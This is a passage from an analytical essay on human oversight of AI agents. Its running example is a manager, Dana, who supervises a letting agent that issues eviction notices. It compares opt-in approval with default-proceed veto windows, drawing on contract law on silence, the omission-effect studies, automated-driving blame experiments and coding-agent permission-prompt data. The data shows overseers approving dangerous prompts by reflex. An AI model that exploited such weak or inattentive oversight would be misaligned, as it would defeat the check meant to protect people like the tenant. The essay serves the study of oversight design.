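Mr Justice Willes accepted that the nephew had intended "in his own mind" to let his uncle have the horse. But the nephew hadn't told his uncle so, and the uncle had no right to impose a sale on him just because he didn't write back to refuse. Like Dana in Welcomed, the nephew stayed silent and wanted the result, but his silence wasn't an acceptance. Another judge thought the case might have been harder if the dispute had been between uncle and nephew.

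Dana's position differs from the one in *Felthouse* because the landlord set up the veto window and Dana agreed to work with it, whereas the uncle invented his rule about silence by himself. *Felthouse* is a closer match for an agent that needs approval and tries to do without it. Suppose Dana's office uses opt-in approval, and the agent writes, "Unless I hear from you by noon, I'll take this as approved." On the reasoning in *Felthouse*, Dana can ignore the message without authorising anything, because the party asking for approval can't decide alone that silence counts as approval.

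American courts make exceptions. In *Vogt v. Madden* (1985), the Idaho Court of Appeals set them out from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. Harold Vogt had farmed Bob Madden's land for two years under spoken agreements to share the profits. He told Madden that he planned to grow beans there in 1981. By Vogt's own account, Madden never said yes. Madden then leased the land to someone else. A jury awarded Vogt $18,540, but the appeals court left him only the $2,000 that Madden owed for earlier years.

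Under the *Restatement*, silence can be acceptance in three situations:

- The silent person takes the benefit of services, having had a chance to refuse them and reason to know that the other side expected payment.
- The person making the offer has indicated that silence will do as an answer, and the silent person intends to accept.
- Previous dealings, or something else, make it reasonable to expect the silent person to give notice of a refusal.

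None of them applied to Madden. The two men's past dealings suggested that silence was not consent, because they had expressly agreed on each earlier year.

The second and third exceptions roughly match the two sides of the dispute about the daydreamer. The second depends on what the silent person intended, as Simmons requires, while the third can bind someone who intended nothing, as Edward would allow. If these rules applied to overseers, Welcomed would fall under the second exception, and Missed might fall under the third if the office had for years relied on Dana to report problems. Williston cautions in *The Law Of Contracts* that silence remains ambiguous even where the offer invites it as an answer, because it can have many causes.

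Lawmakers have been stricter where sellers could exploit this ambiguity. Under the United Nations convention on international sales, quoted in UNILEX's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*, silence "does not in itself amount to acceptance". *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) exempts consumers from paying for goods they never ordered, even if they don't respond.

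A customer who has joined a product-of-the-month plan is in a different position. In American plans of this kind, the seller sends each item and bills for it unless the subscriber rejects it in time. Federal regulators have had a rule for these plans since 1973 and reopened the question of how to regulate such marketing in 2026, according to Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking, Seeks Comments by April 13, 2026* (2026). The subscriber counts as the buyer of each item, even if they haven't thought about the plan for months. The only choice that is clearly the subscriber's is the decision to join. Similarly, if Dana agreed to the veto window in January and never opens a message again, Dana's one real decision was about the arrangement, not about any tenant.

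### Laws without a signature

The US Constitution contains a default-proceed rule for bills. The president has ten days after receiving a bill, excluding Sundays, to sign it or return it to Congress with objections. If the president does neither, the bill becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents its return, in which case the bill fails. James Madison first used this "pocket veto" in 1812, according to *The Pocket Veto* (Fisher, 2001). Because a president's silence can enact a bill or defeat it depending on whether Congress is in session, silence alone doesn't show that the president approves.

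A recent example is the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, which limits large investors' purchases of single-family homes and became law without President Trump's signature at midnight on 11 July 2026. Trump had cancelled a signing ceremony in June, then announced that he would not sign, in protest at the Senate's failure to pass a voter-ID bill. JURIST's *Bipartisan housing measure poised to become law as Trump withholds signature* (2026) explains that he could not use a pocket veto because Congress was still holding brief formal sessions. The previous unsigned law dated from 2016, when President Obama let an extension of sanctions on Iran take effect and called it "unnecessary", according to O'Donnell's *Trump undercuts GOP midterms message with snub of housing bill* (2026).

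Trump's silence seems to meet Simmons's conditions. He knew what his silence would do, had ten days to act, and could have vetoed the bill. The House had passed it by 358 votes to 32, however, which was more than the two-thirds needed there to override a veto. If consenting doesn't require approval, he may have consented. But he told everyone that his silence was not an endorsement, which an ordinary board member doesn't do.

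American practice can accommodate both points. A bill the president does not return becomes law as if he had signed it, but the official wording, according to THOMAS, the Library of Congress's former website on legislation, is that it "has become a law without his approval". ABC News' *Senators celebrate bipartisan housing bill becoming law despite Trump's refusal to sign* (2026) reports that members of both parties celebrated the housing act as an achievement, and it is natural to call Congress its author.

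But Trump had a larger part in it than the missing signature suggests. He had called for the limit on investors in January, and O'Donnell reports that including it was critical to winning the White House's support. Someone can shape a decision and still decline to put their name to it. Dana would be in a similar position after writing the agent's instructions and then staying silent about a notice that followed from them. A button labelled "Let it go without my approval" would at least let Dana permit a notice without endorsing it, though some managers would surely use it to get the evictions they wanted while keeping their names off the letters.

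### Regulations that nobody rejects

The UK Parliament uses both designs for statutory instruments, the detailed regulations that ministers make under powers in existing Acts. Under the affirmative procedure, Parliament must actively approve an instrument. Under the usual form of the negative procedure, the minister signs the instrument into law first, and either House can annul it within 40 days. If neither does, *Living on a prayer (motion)* (Vangimalla and West, 2022) describes Parliament as "deemed to have consented". The negative procedure is more common. In the 2023-24 session, ministers had laid 270 instruments under its usual form by May 2024, compared with 136 drafts under the affirmative procedure (England, 2024, *Statutory Instruments Dashboard 2023-24*).

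A signed instrument is already law, so annulling it is more like an undo button than a veto window, though by convention ministers try to leave at least 21 days before it takes effect. In a rarer version, the minister lays a draft and can sign it only if neither House rejects it within 40 days. That is a true default-proceed design, and England counted 12 examples.

Members of Parliament almost never use the negative veto. *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process* (Fox and Fowler, 2021) reports that the House of Commons has rejected only six signed instruments since 1946, four of them in 1951 and the last in 1979. In *The dangers of delegated legislation*, Mitchell cites a count by the former Lord Chief Justice Lord Judge, covering both Houses and all procedures, which found that Parliament had rejected 17 of 170,000 instruments since 1950.

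Part of the explanation is that objecting is not easy. The government controls most of the Commons timetable, so it largely decides whether members can debate a motion to annul. In the session of 2019 to 2021, members put down motions against 13 negative instruments. The government found time to debate eight, five of them after the 40 days were over. For a member without powerful allies, this looks like a failure of Simmons's fourth condition. But obstruction can't explain most of the silence, because ministers laid 904 negative instruments in that session, and for nearly all of them no member of the Commons tried to object.

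Requiring approval doesn't guarantee much attention either. Vangimalla and West found that the median Commons debate lasted 20 minutes under the affirmative procedure and 70 minutes under the negative one. Thirty-seven of the affirmative debates ended within ten minutes. They suggest that members examine instruments more seriously when they have chosen to debate them. That may be right, but the comparison leaves out the hundreds of negative instruments that were never debated, so it doesn't show that the negative procedure produces more scrutiny overall.

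Under either procedure, people would normally say that the minister made the regulations. They could add that Parliament approved them after an affirmative vote, but saying so after 40 days of silence would be misleading, even though the law treats Parliament as having consented.

Some licensing and planning laws treat a permit as granted when the authority misses its deadline. An American court took a similar approach in *Cole-McIntyre-Norfleet Co. v. Holloway*, where a seller was slow to respond to an order for meal. The seller could have written to reject the order on any day, and its salesman had weekly chances to tell the buyer. The court found the delay unreasonable and treated the seller's silence as acceptance.

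Rules like these protect the person who is waiting and penalise delay by the person who should have answered. They don't require anyone to assume that the seller or the official secretly agreed. When a permit takes effect without review, the applicant drew up the plans and the legislature made the rule, but no official has judged whether the building is safe. The rule may still be fair to the applicant, but a neighbour who loses their daylight could reasonably ask who decided that. The tenant is more like the neighbour than the applicant, because the noon deadline doesn't protect the tenant.

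### What silence is evidence of

Even when silence isn't consent, it may be a good sign that the person would have agreed. Simmons distinguishes consent from acts that "imply consent" only in the sense that the person would have consented if asked. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends a view closer to this one, on which tacit consent is a reasonable presumption that someone actually consents, though further evidence can overturn it. How reasonable the presumption is depends on how often the person agrees and how often they are paying attention.

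Let q be the chance that Dana would endorse a proposal after considering it, and let a be the chance that Dana considers it in time. Suppose Dana vetoes a proposal exactly when Dana considers and rejects it, and is just as likely to consider bad proposals as good ones. The chance of a veto is then a(1 − q), so the chance of silence is 1 − a(1 − q).

Dana never vetoes a proposal that Dana would endorse, so every such proposal ends in silence. The chance that Dana would endorse a proposal, given silence, is therefore q / (1 − a(1 − q)). When Dana considers a proposal, Dana stays silent only if Dana endorses it, so the share of silences in which Dana considered the proposal is aq / (1 − a(1 − q)).

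The table shows what happens to 1,000 proposals when Dana would endorse nine in ten.

| | Attentive Dana (a = 0.95) | Inattentive Dana (a = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Dana considers and vetoes | 95 | 20 |
| Dana considers, endorses and stays silent | 855 | 180 |
| Dana never considers, but would have endorsed | 45 | 720 |
| Dana never considers, and would have rejected | 5 | 80 |
| Chance that Dana would endorse, given silence | 0.99 | 0.92 |
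| Share of silences that Dana considered | 0.94 | 0.18 |

An inattentive Dana's silence still predicts agreement 92 per cent of the time, although more than four in five of those silences express no view. This is almost entirely because the agent proposes something Dana would accept 90 per cent of the time, so silence would predict agreement that often even if Dana never looked at anything. Dana's attention matters much more with a worse agent. If Dana would endorse only half the proposals, silence predicts agreement about 95 per cent of the time when Dana is attentive and about 56 per cent when Dana is not.

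The two measures can differ even more if Dana chooses well what to read. Suppose Dana considers 95 per cent of the proposals that deserve rejection, perhaps because they have odd subject lines, but only 10 per cent of the others. Silence then predicts agreement 99 per cent of the time, just as it did for the attentive Dana, yet Dana has considered only about a tenth of the silent proposals. This is an excellent way to catch mistakes, but it does almost nothing to make each decision Dana's own.

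A proposal can also be wrong even if Dana would have endorsed it. Dana might well have endorsed the notice to the tenant who had paid, since the agent's records showed arrears. The calculation estimates only what Dana would have thought, so a confident estimate doesn't protect a tenant when Dana would have been wrong.

The assumption that Dana vetoes whatever Dana rejects is also optimistic. Lackey (2018) argues in *Silence and Objecting* that a common account of what we may infer from silence describes an ideal world and ignores systematically marginalised people. A junior manager on a temporary contract may think a notice is wrong and say nothing. If an attentive Dana with q at 0.9 pressed Stop for only half of the notices Dana rejected, silence would predict agreement about 94 per cent of the time instead of 99. So pressure that is too mild to stop silence from being consent on Simmons's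 account can still make silence worse evidence of what the person thinks.

A landlord who looks only at the number of vetoes can't tell these situations apart. The inattentive Dana vetoes 2 per cent of proposals, and so would a Dana who read everything and agreed with 98 per cent of it. Lord Judge's figure of 17 rejections in 170,000 could likewise come from a Parliament that agreed with nearly everything or from one that seldom looked.

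The landlord could pick some notices that went out without a response from Dana and ask Dana to judge them afresh, using the bank statements. If Dana endorsed nearly all of them, the landlord would have good evidence that the agent proposes what Dana would choose. Dana would still not have consented to the notices that went out unread.

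## How people blame overseers who did not intervene

Most people who hear about the eviction notice will judge Dana without first deciding whether silence is consent or a way of doing harm. They will probably judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful omission, a tendency psychologists call the omission effect. This tendency alone suggests they would blame Dana less in Tolerated than in Approved. But in experiments on partly automated cars, people heavily blame drivers who fail to correct the car's mistakes, even when they accept that the driver was in a poor position to do so.

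### A tennis player's dinner

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, asked 57 students to judge John, a club tennis player who is about to face Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing, and in another, Lendl orders it himself and John says nothing. In both, John hopes the dressing will give Lendl a stomach ache.

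Thirty-seven of the 57 students (65 per cent) rated John's silence as less bad than his recommendation, and only one rated it as worse. In a second story, a witness protects a guilty driver either by lying to the police or by keeping quiet, and 39 students (68 per cent) judged keeping quiet more favourably. Students who made a distinction rated the two an average of about 28 points apart on a 100-point scale. Most students would also have made John pay Lendl more in damages for speaking than for staying silent.

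They might have assumed that someone who acts wants the harm more. To test this, Spranca and colleagues rewrote the story so that John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it. Of the 35 people who judged the intentions equal in at least one of two such stories, only 12 still thought the act was worse. The researchers also made other changes, such as leaving out how the story ended, so the drop may not be entirely due to intention. Still, if people knew that Dana would have clicked Approve, many might see little difference between Approved and Welcomed.

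Most of the students who judged John less harshly when he said nothing said they did so because he played a smaller part in causing the stomach ache. Cushman and Young (2011) similarly argue that the difference between acts and omissions affects moral judgement mainly by changing what people think caused the harm.

Later experiments by Spranca and colleagues tested which features of omissions matter to people. In one story, a soldier avoids a difficult mission by missing a radio message. Fourteen of 27 people thought worse of him if he blocked the antenna by standing still beside it than if he left it pointing the wrong way. He does nothing in either version, but when the antenna points the wrong way, he would have missed the message even if he had been somewhere else. So many people seem to use something like the test of what would have happened with Dana asleep. That test favors the overseer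 under default-proceed, because the proposal would have gone ahead anyway. Hardly anyone cared how many ways there were to bring about the harm, which is what Bennett measured, though he didn't think it mattered morally either.

This leniency may persist under default-proceed, even though silence there changes the tenant's situation and a click would preserve it. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron tested people's reactions to stories in which something changes unless a person acts. People still reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that came from action, and still preferred inaction. They seem to have favoured inaction more than the status quo.

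The tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions has replicated fairly well. *Omission bias*, a preregistered replication with 313 participants, found the effect when different people judged the act and the omission, so it doesn't depend on seeing the two side by side. The meta-analysis *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) found a moderate effect overall and some signs that journals had favoured positive results.

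Critics doubt that the omission effect, the tendency to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions, shows a general preference for omissions. Willemsen and Reuter (2016), in *Is there really an omission effect?*, argue that earlier experiments compared the breach of a strict rule with the breach of a weaker one, and that the effect vanished when they made the rules equivalent. For example, most people think it is wrong to trick someone into eating what will make them ill, but fewer think a player has to look after a rival's diet. A perfectly fair test is hard to design, though, because turning an act into an omission often changes which duties apply.

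The criticism matters for overseers because Dana's job is to stop bad notices. When Spranca and colleagues asked people why the silent witness was less bad than the lying one, some said that finding the guilty driver was the police's job. Dana is more like the police than the witness, so people may excuse Dana's silence less readily than John's.

People also seem to expect leniency for omissions and to act on it. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Would Rather Let Bad Things Happen Than Cause Them* describes research by DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban suggesting that people prefer omissions because they know others will think worse of them for causing harm. A manager who expects an audit might therefore prefer default-proceed for reasons unrelated to the tenants. A log showing when Dana opened each proposal, as well as what Dana clicked, would make silence a less attractive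 way to avoid blame.

### Choosing the verb after the verdict

If people blame Dana more for sending the notice than for letting it go out, it matters how they decide which of these Dana did. *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist* describes an experiment that Knobe published with Fiery Cushman and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in 2008. A doctor disconnects an unconscious homeless man from a respirator. The man would have lived two weeks at most and never woken up. Some participants read that the doctor thought the man deserved to die with dignity. Others read that the doctor saw him as a "bum" who was wasting the doctor's time.

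The doctor makes the same movement in both versions and hopes the man will die. Yet people who read about the compassionate doctor tended to say he allowed the man's life to end, while those who read about the contemptuous one tended to say he ended it. Even among readers of the compassionate version, those who generally disapproved of euthanasia were less inclined to say "allowed".

This makes the label a poor way to settle blame. Suppose an investigator learns that Dana made a cruel joke about the tenant on Thursday morning, and therefore describes Dana as having sent the notice in Tolerated. If the investigator then argues that Dana deserves more blame because sending is worse than allowing, the investigator has counted the joke twice.

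Knobe thinks moral considerations are built into the way people apply such concepts. A rival explanation is that people first want to blame someone and then pick a description that justifies the blame. Knobe rejects this, partly because patients whose brain injuries had blunted their emotional responses showed a similar pattern when judging whether a company chairman had intentionally harmed the environment. The investigator has the same problem under either explanation, because the description already contains some of the moral judgement it is supposed to support.

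However, what people call an act and how much they blame someone for it don't always change together. Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues, in *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, found that a person's intentions affected whether participants thought an act was wrong, while the order of its good and bad effects affected whether participants called it a killing. If participants had judged whether the act was wrong by whether it counted as killing, the order of effects should have changed both judgements.

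In *How do people use ‘killing’, ‘letting die’ and related bioethical concepts?* (2020), 184 medical students and professionals and 122 laypeople described doctors' conduct in end-of-life cases. Their descriptions depended most on whether the doctor had followed the patient's wishes. They tended to see the illness as the cause of death if the doctor had, and the doctor as the cause if not. Whether the doctor had acted or refrained made a smaller difference, and only to the laypeople. The professionals seem to have used "allowing" to mean something close to "doing what the patient was entitled to ask for".

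This affects the evidence for Foot's and Woollard's theories, which consists largely of intuitions about short cases. It doesn't refute the theories themselves, since someone can ask whether a sequence of events was already under way without relying on intuitions about whether a verb fits. Rickless suspected that the enemy who takes away the firefighter's net looks like a killer partly because of his malice, and the respirator experiment gives some support to this. The two cases about the man who uses a net to save his wife are better evidence, because his motive is the same in both.

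An employer can avoid some of the difficulty by writing down what Dana read and when, and what a click would have done, before anyone decides whether Dana "sent" the letter.

### Two drivers, one pedestrian

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and six colleagues studied a situation much closer to Dana's. In most of their stories, a car has a main driver and a monitor, whose job is to step in if the main driver makes a mistake. Either can be a human or a machine. Tesla's Autopilot, where the machine drives and the human monitors, is the arrangement most like Dana's.

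The stories end in one of two ways. In a "bad intervention", the main driver is on a safe course and the monitor swerves into a pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the main driver is heading for a pedestrian and the monitor fails to swerve. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers analysed the two ratings together on a 100-point scale.

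When only the monitor made a mistake, people put most of the blame on the monitor, whether it was a human or a machine. When both drivers made a mistake, people blamed humans more than machines. The gap was about 17 points in the first experiment, which had 786 participants, and it made little difference which driver was the monitor.

The gap seems to come from people blaming the machine less when a human is involved. In a car with machines in both roles, the main driver's rating was 68. With a human monitor, it was 57, although the machine drove the same way. In the second experiment, a fully automated car scored 76 and a car with a human monitor scored 60. If the same holds for eviction agents, a landlord could reduce the blame on the agent by appointing Dana to watch it, even if Dana never stops anything.

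The results also allow a rough comparison between wrongly overriding and failing to override. The table gives the ratings implied by the researchers' statistical model for the second experiment.

| Monitor | Wrongly overrides a safe driver | Fails to override a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 82 | 68 |
| Machine | 79 | 51 |

People blamed a monitor who did nothing less than one who overrode wrongly, as the omission effect would predict, by 14 points for humans and 28 for machines. Some or all of this difference could instead come from how blame is shared. When a monitor fails to override, the main driver has also made a mistake and can take some of the blame, whereas a monitor who overrides wrongly is the only one at fault. Human monitors who failed to act still received a rating of 68, which is high for an omission, so people clearly don't treat them as bystanders.

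Awad and Levine leave open why people blame the machine less. They mention earlier findings that people prefer to explain events by voluntary choices rather than physical causes, which could make the human's failure seem the better explanation. People may also be unsure whether a machine can deserve blame, but that uncertainty alone wouldn't explain why they blame the same machine more when no human is there. Perhaps people first look for a person to blame, and blame the machine only if they can't find one.

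People blamed the machine less both when a human monitored it and when it monitored a human driver. A more charitable explanation for the first case is that people expect less of a machine with a human monitor, because its makers never promised that it could manage alone. That doesn't justify the second case, because a machine meant to catch human mistakes shouldn't be excused for having a human nearby.

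The extra blame on humans was much smaller in some of the later experiments. It was about 11 points among 375 people who read realistic newspaper articles, and about 4 points in dilemmas where the drivers had to hit either one pedestrian or five. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, it was less than 3 points, so people blamed the machine almost as much as the human. That small gap probably isn't a fluke, because humans were blamed more in 33 of the 40 demographic groups the researchers compared.

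This weakens one of the paper's practical conclusions, that juries would be too lenient with manufacturers and governments may therefore need to set the safety standards. The jury in the Key Largo Autopilot case blamed the driver more than Tesla, but it was hardly lenient with the company.

Awad and Levine conjecture that the same pattern may appear where machines work with judges, doctors or financial analysts. Letting agents could be another example, but a mistaken eviction notice is very different from a death on the road, and Dana has until noon to decide rather than a second or two. The experiments also never had the car wait for a human to approve its course, so they can't show whether people would blame Dana more for clicking Approve.

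### Drivers who could hardly have taken over

The human monitor in those stories could have swerved. Real supervisors are often less able to respond, because people find it hard to stay alert while a machine does the work. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested whether people take this into account.

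The researchers, most of them at Delft University of Technology, gave each of 250 people one of five stories. In every story, a car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then meets a situation it can't handle and asks the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to, and the car crashes. In one version, the driver has been paying full attention. In the others, the driver is looking for a podcast, reading the news, wondering what to have for dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

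Participants rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower than attentive ones for awareness of the situation, and also thought them less able to take over. This lower perceived ability had no detectable effect on how responsible they held the driver. They held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones, and drivers whose minds wandered no less responsible than those listening to a podcast. Compared with the driver, they rated the manufacturer about 56 points less responsible and the car about 65 points less.

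The study can't rule out a small effect of ability. At the upper end of the researchers' estimate, a driver who seemed 20 points less able to take over would be judged about 5 points less responsible. Participants may also have thought that a driver who looks for a podcast can't use the distraction as an excuse, which is the reasoning behind tracing. That reasoning is fair for the podcast, but less so for a driver whose mind wanders during hours of watching a car drive itself. It doesn't apply to the attentive driver, whom people still held mainly responsible. However, participants weren't told why this driver failed to take over, and they may have imagined someone who was too slow.

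Beckers and colleagues contrast their results with studies of cars that have no steering wheel, pedals or override button. In those studies, people shifted responsibility from the person in the car to the vehicle or its maker. So people would probably excuse Dana in Blocked, at least if they knew the button didn't work. They might be much less forgiving if the button worked but the veto window was too short for her to read the rent records, because it is easier to see that she had a button than that she had no fair chance to find out she should press it.

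People who mentioned the manufacturer's shortcomings when explaining their judgments tended to hold the driver less responsible and the manufacturer more responsible. This suggests that information about the design might reduce blame on the driver, though it doesn't show that telling everyone about the design would change their minds. An incident report that mentions only Dana's failure to click is likely to lead people to blame Dana more.

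### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position these drivers are in a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over what it did. This protects the system and its makers at the operator's expense.

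One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators were relying on what the panel showed them, though it is easy to call what followed operator error. Dana could be in a similar position if the agent writes "two months in arrears" without indicating that the figure comes from records that don't include the misdirected payment.

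Htin's term for the Uber safety driver, "liability sponge", suggests a more deliberate arrangement, in which a company may keep a person in the loop mainly to absorb liability rather than to prevent harm. One test is whether the company would still pay for the post if the overseer could never take the blame. A landlord would have good reason to keep paying a manager who catches mistaken notices every week, but little reason to keep paying one who has no time to read them.

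An overseer is in a moral crumple zone only when the blame they take is out of proportion to the control they had. If Dana had seen proof of the tenant's payment and let the notice go out to avoid a phone call, people would be right to blame Dana, however badly the landlord had designed the system.

Employers can reply that Dana took the job and the salary knowing that the work involved stopping bad notices. Lifeguards who ignore someone drowning can't complain that people blame them and not the other swimmers. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Dana was just a bystander, and it helps explain why Dana's silence is worse than that of a visitor who happens to see the screen.

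But Dana took the job agreeing to check notices with reasonable care, which nobody can do without time to read them. Carmakers make a similar argument from consent when their terms of use require drivers to stay vigilant at all times. Signing the terms doesn't make drivers more alert, and many have probably never heard how quickly attention fades when a machine is in control. Someone who underestimates a risk for that reason has accepted less than the contract suggests.

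Dana's acceptance also doesn't make the landlord any less responsible. There is no reason to think the two must divide a fixed amount of blame. Two managers who both ignore a notice can each be fully to blame for it, and so can a careless manager and a landlord who built a careless system. In the car experiments, though, people blamed the machine less when a human shared the driving, as if they were dividing a fixed amount.

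The reply is strongest if the job stays much as it was when Dana took it. Suppose Dana started with twenty notices a day and the landlord later raised the number to four hundred. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 72 seconds for each notice, even if Dana does nothing else. Dana should probably have complained, and might deserve some blame for keeping quiet for a year. But the landlord could have calculated how little time Dana would have for each notice before raising the number.

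## Opt-in or default-proceed: the evidence and the argument

If Dana has only 72 seconds for each notice, some will go unread, and the landlord has to decide what happens to them. Unread notices stay in the queue under opt-in approval and go out at noon under default-proceed.

The case for opt-in approval rests mainly on this difference. Opt-in approval also requires an act that someone can answer for. A tenant or a judge can ask why Dana clicked Approve, whereas Dana's silence may not have been a response to the proposal.

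The case for default-proceed is that most proposals are fine and delaying them causes problems. Under default-proceed, repairs, reminders and correct notices go ahead on time whether or not Dana is at the desk. A manager who doesn't have to click four hundred times a day might also have more attention for the ten proposals that look odd.

Default-proceed would save a conscientious manager less time than this suggests. If Dana reads every proposal under both designs, it saves only the clicks, or about 13 minutes a day at two seconds per click. It can save Dana more time only if some actions go ahead without anyone looking at them.

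### A thousand proposals

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 proposals, 20 of which would do harm. Dana considers 80 per cent of the proposals in time and spots nine in ten of the harmful ones among them. For simplicity, suppose also that Dana never rejects a good proposal.

Dana considers 16 of the 20 harmful proposals and stops 14.4 of them on average. That leaves 1.6 that Dana reads and misjudges and 4 that she never considers. All 5.6 go ahead under default-proceed, but only the 1.6 go ahead under opt-in approval, because the 4 unread ones stay in the queue, along with 196 unread good proposals.

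This assumes that Dana does not approve unread proposals. If Dana approves all of them, opt-in approval lets through the same 5.6 harmful actions as default-proceed. If Dana approves a share r of them, opt-in approval lets through 1.6 + 4r harmful actions and holds up 196(1 − r) good ones.

| Design | Harmful actions that go ahead | Good actions held up |
|---|---|---|
| Default-proceed | 5.6 | 0 |
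| Opt-in approval, no reflex approval (r = 0) | 1.6 | 196 |
| Opt-in approval, half of unread prompts clicked through (r = 0.5) | 3.6 | 98 |
| Opt-in approval, all unread prompts clicked through (r = 1) | 5.6 | 0 |

The advantage of opt-in approval therefore depends on inattentive managers failing to respond. It protects tenants well when the manager is asleep, because nothing proceeds without a click, but much less when the manager is at the desk, bored and approving proposals to clear the queue.

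The choice between opt-in and default-proceed affects only the unread proposals, and 49 in every 50 of those are good. So unless r is 1, opt-in approval delays 49 good actions for each extra harmful one it stops. A landlord should prefer opt-in approval if one false eviction notice is worse than 49 correct notices going out late, which it very probably is. For an agent that reorders light bulbs, 49 late deliveries might well be worse than one wrong box, which would favor default-proceed.

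Default-proceed looks better if Dana is good at choosing what to read. Suppose Dana reads 95 per cent of the harmful proposals, perhaps because the amounts look odd, but still only 80 per cent of the good ones. The unread proposals then include 1 harmful one and 196 good ones, so opt-in approval holds up 196 good actions to stop one more harmful one.

Default-proceed might also free Dana to read more. With these numbers, that can't make it better than opt-in approval if Dana never approves by reflex, because Dana would misjudge 2 harmful proposals even after considering every proposal, compared with 1.6 under opt-in. But if Dana would click through half the unread prompts under opt-in, default-proceed does better if it gets Dana to consider more than about 91 per cent of proposals. The choice therefore depends on how often people click without reading, and on whether fewer prompts make them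 read more carefully.

### Drone operators and pilots

The most direct comparisons of the two designs are about twenty years old and concern people supervising several drones. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews experiments by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper in which people controlled up to four drones. Performance, awareness of the situation and trust were all higher under management by consent (opt-in approval) than under management by exception (default-proceed).

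That result may not be robust. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, describe the same work as two studies. The first favoured consent, but the second found no difference. They also point out that the experiments applied one level of automation to everything from steering to mission planning, which makes it hard to tell which tasks benefited from consent.

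In their own experiment, twelve people each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. In the most automated version, the software armed and fired the weapons itself, and a box appeared up to 30 seconds before each action so the operator could veto it. These operators showed signs of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's answer without checking it. Yet Cummings and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that management by exception can improve performance. Both could be true if the design is faster when the computer is right and worse when it is wrong.

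Cummings and colleagues give an example from the Iraq war, when the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The system was operating by exception, and its operators had about 15 seconds to veto a computer solution. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators lacked training. Requiring approval might have saved the aircraft, but the same operators would still have had to base their decisions on those displays.

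Reflex approval was already a problem in this research. In one experiment with four to eight armed drones, operators who had to approve each plan grew used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and the drones attacked more things that weren't targets. The airline pilots in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* often missed conflicts in what the automation proposed, especially under time pressure and when the automation did more than they expected. Dana might likewise check that a notice names the right flat but miss that the agent has also reported the tenant to a credit agency.

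A veto is also hard to time. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods gave air traffic controllers and pilots a series of imagined future incidents under a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. Controllers who wanted to step in early found it hard to justify because nothing had gone wrong yet. If they waited for better evidence, they had to take over in the middle of a worsening situation.

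Dana could face the same bind at half past eleven. A slightly odd figure in the rent records may not seem enough to overrule the agent, and the bank may not confirm the error until two. Under opt-in approval, Dana can leave the proposal in the queue while waiting for the bank, without justifying a veto. This advantage doesn't depend on lapses. A landlord could add a similar option to default-proceed with a button that extends the veto window without requiring a reason.

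These studies are useful history, but they can't settle the question for AI agents, because their subjects were mostly trained people whose only task was supervision, whereas many people now approve an agent's actions while doing other work.

### How people answer permission prompts

Most of the recent evidence comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Giri and Raina's *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (2026) reports that, over one week, the command-line version of Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, asked permission before 15.8 per cent of its actions, and users approved 97.1 per cent of those requests.

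A high approval rate, like a low number of vetoes, doesn't prove that the overseer is inattentive, because nearly all the proposed commands may be harmless. To detect reflexive approval, someone has to plant a proposal that the overseer should reject.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They knew that researchers were evaluating them, but not what the researchers were measuring. Once in each session, the text of a prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. Auto mode, an automated check, blocked the same commands in 937 of the 1,053 cases (89 per cent).

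The testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. If testers who considered a prompt spotted the danger nine times in ten, as Dana does in the worked example, then they considered about 19 per cent of prompts at first and under 6 per cent later. Some may instead have read the command carefully and failed to see that it was dangerous. More knowledge would have helped those testers more than extra time.

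Adding a human check to auto mode would hardly have improved it. Auto mode blocked 937 commands, including 800 that people approved. People rejected only 6 that it allowed, so blocking every command that either rejected would have raised the total to 943.

These figures probably exaggerate people's carelessness. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a dangerous command threatened nothing they owned. Anthropic used the study to justify a change to its own product, and it has a commercial interest in letting agents run for longer. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands. A program that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent, so the 89 per cent means little unless we know how often auto mode blocks harmless work. At one company using auto mode, about 10 per cent of sessions included a refusal.

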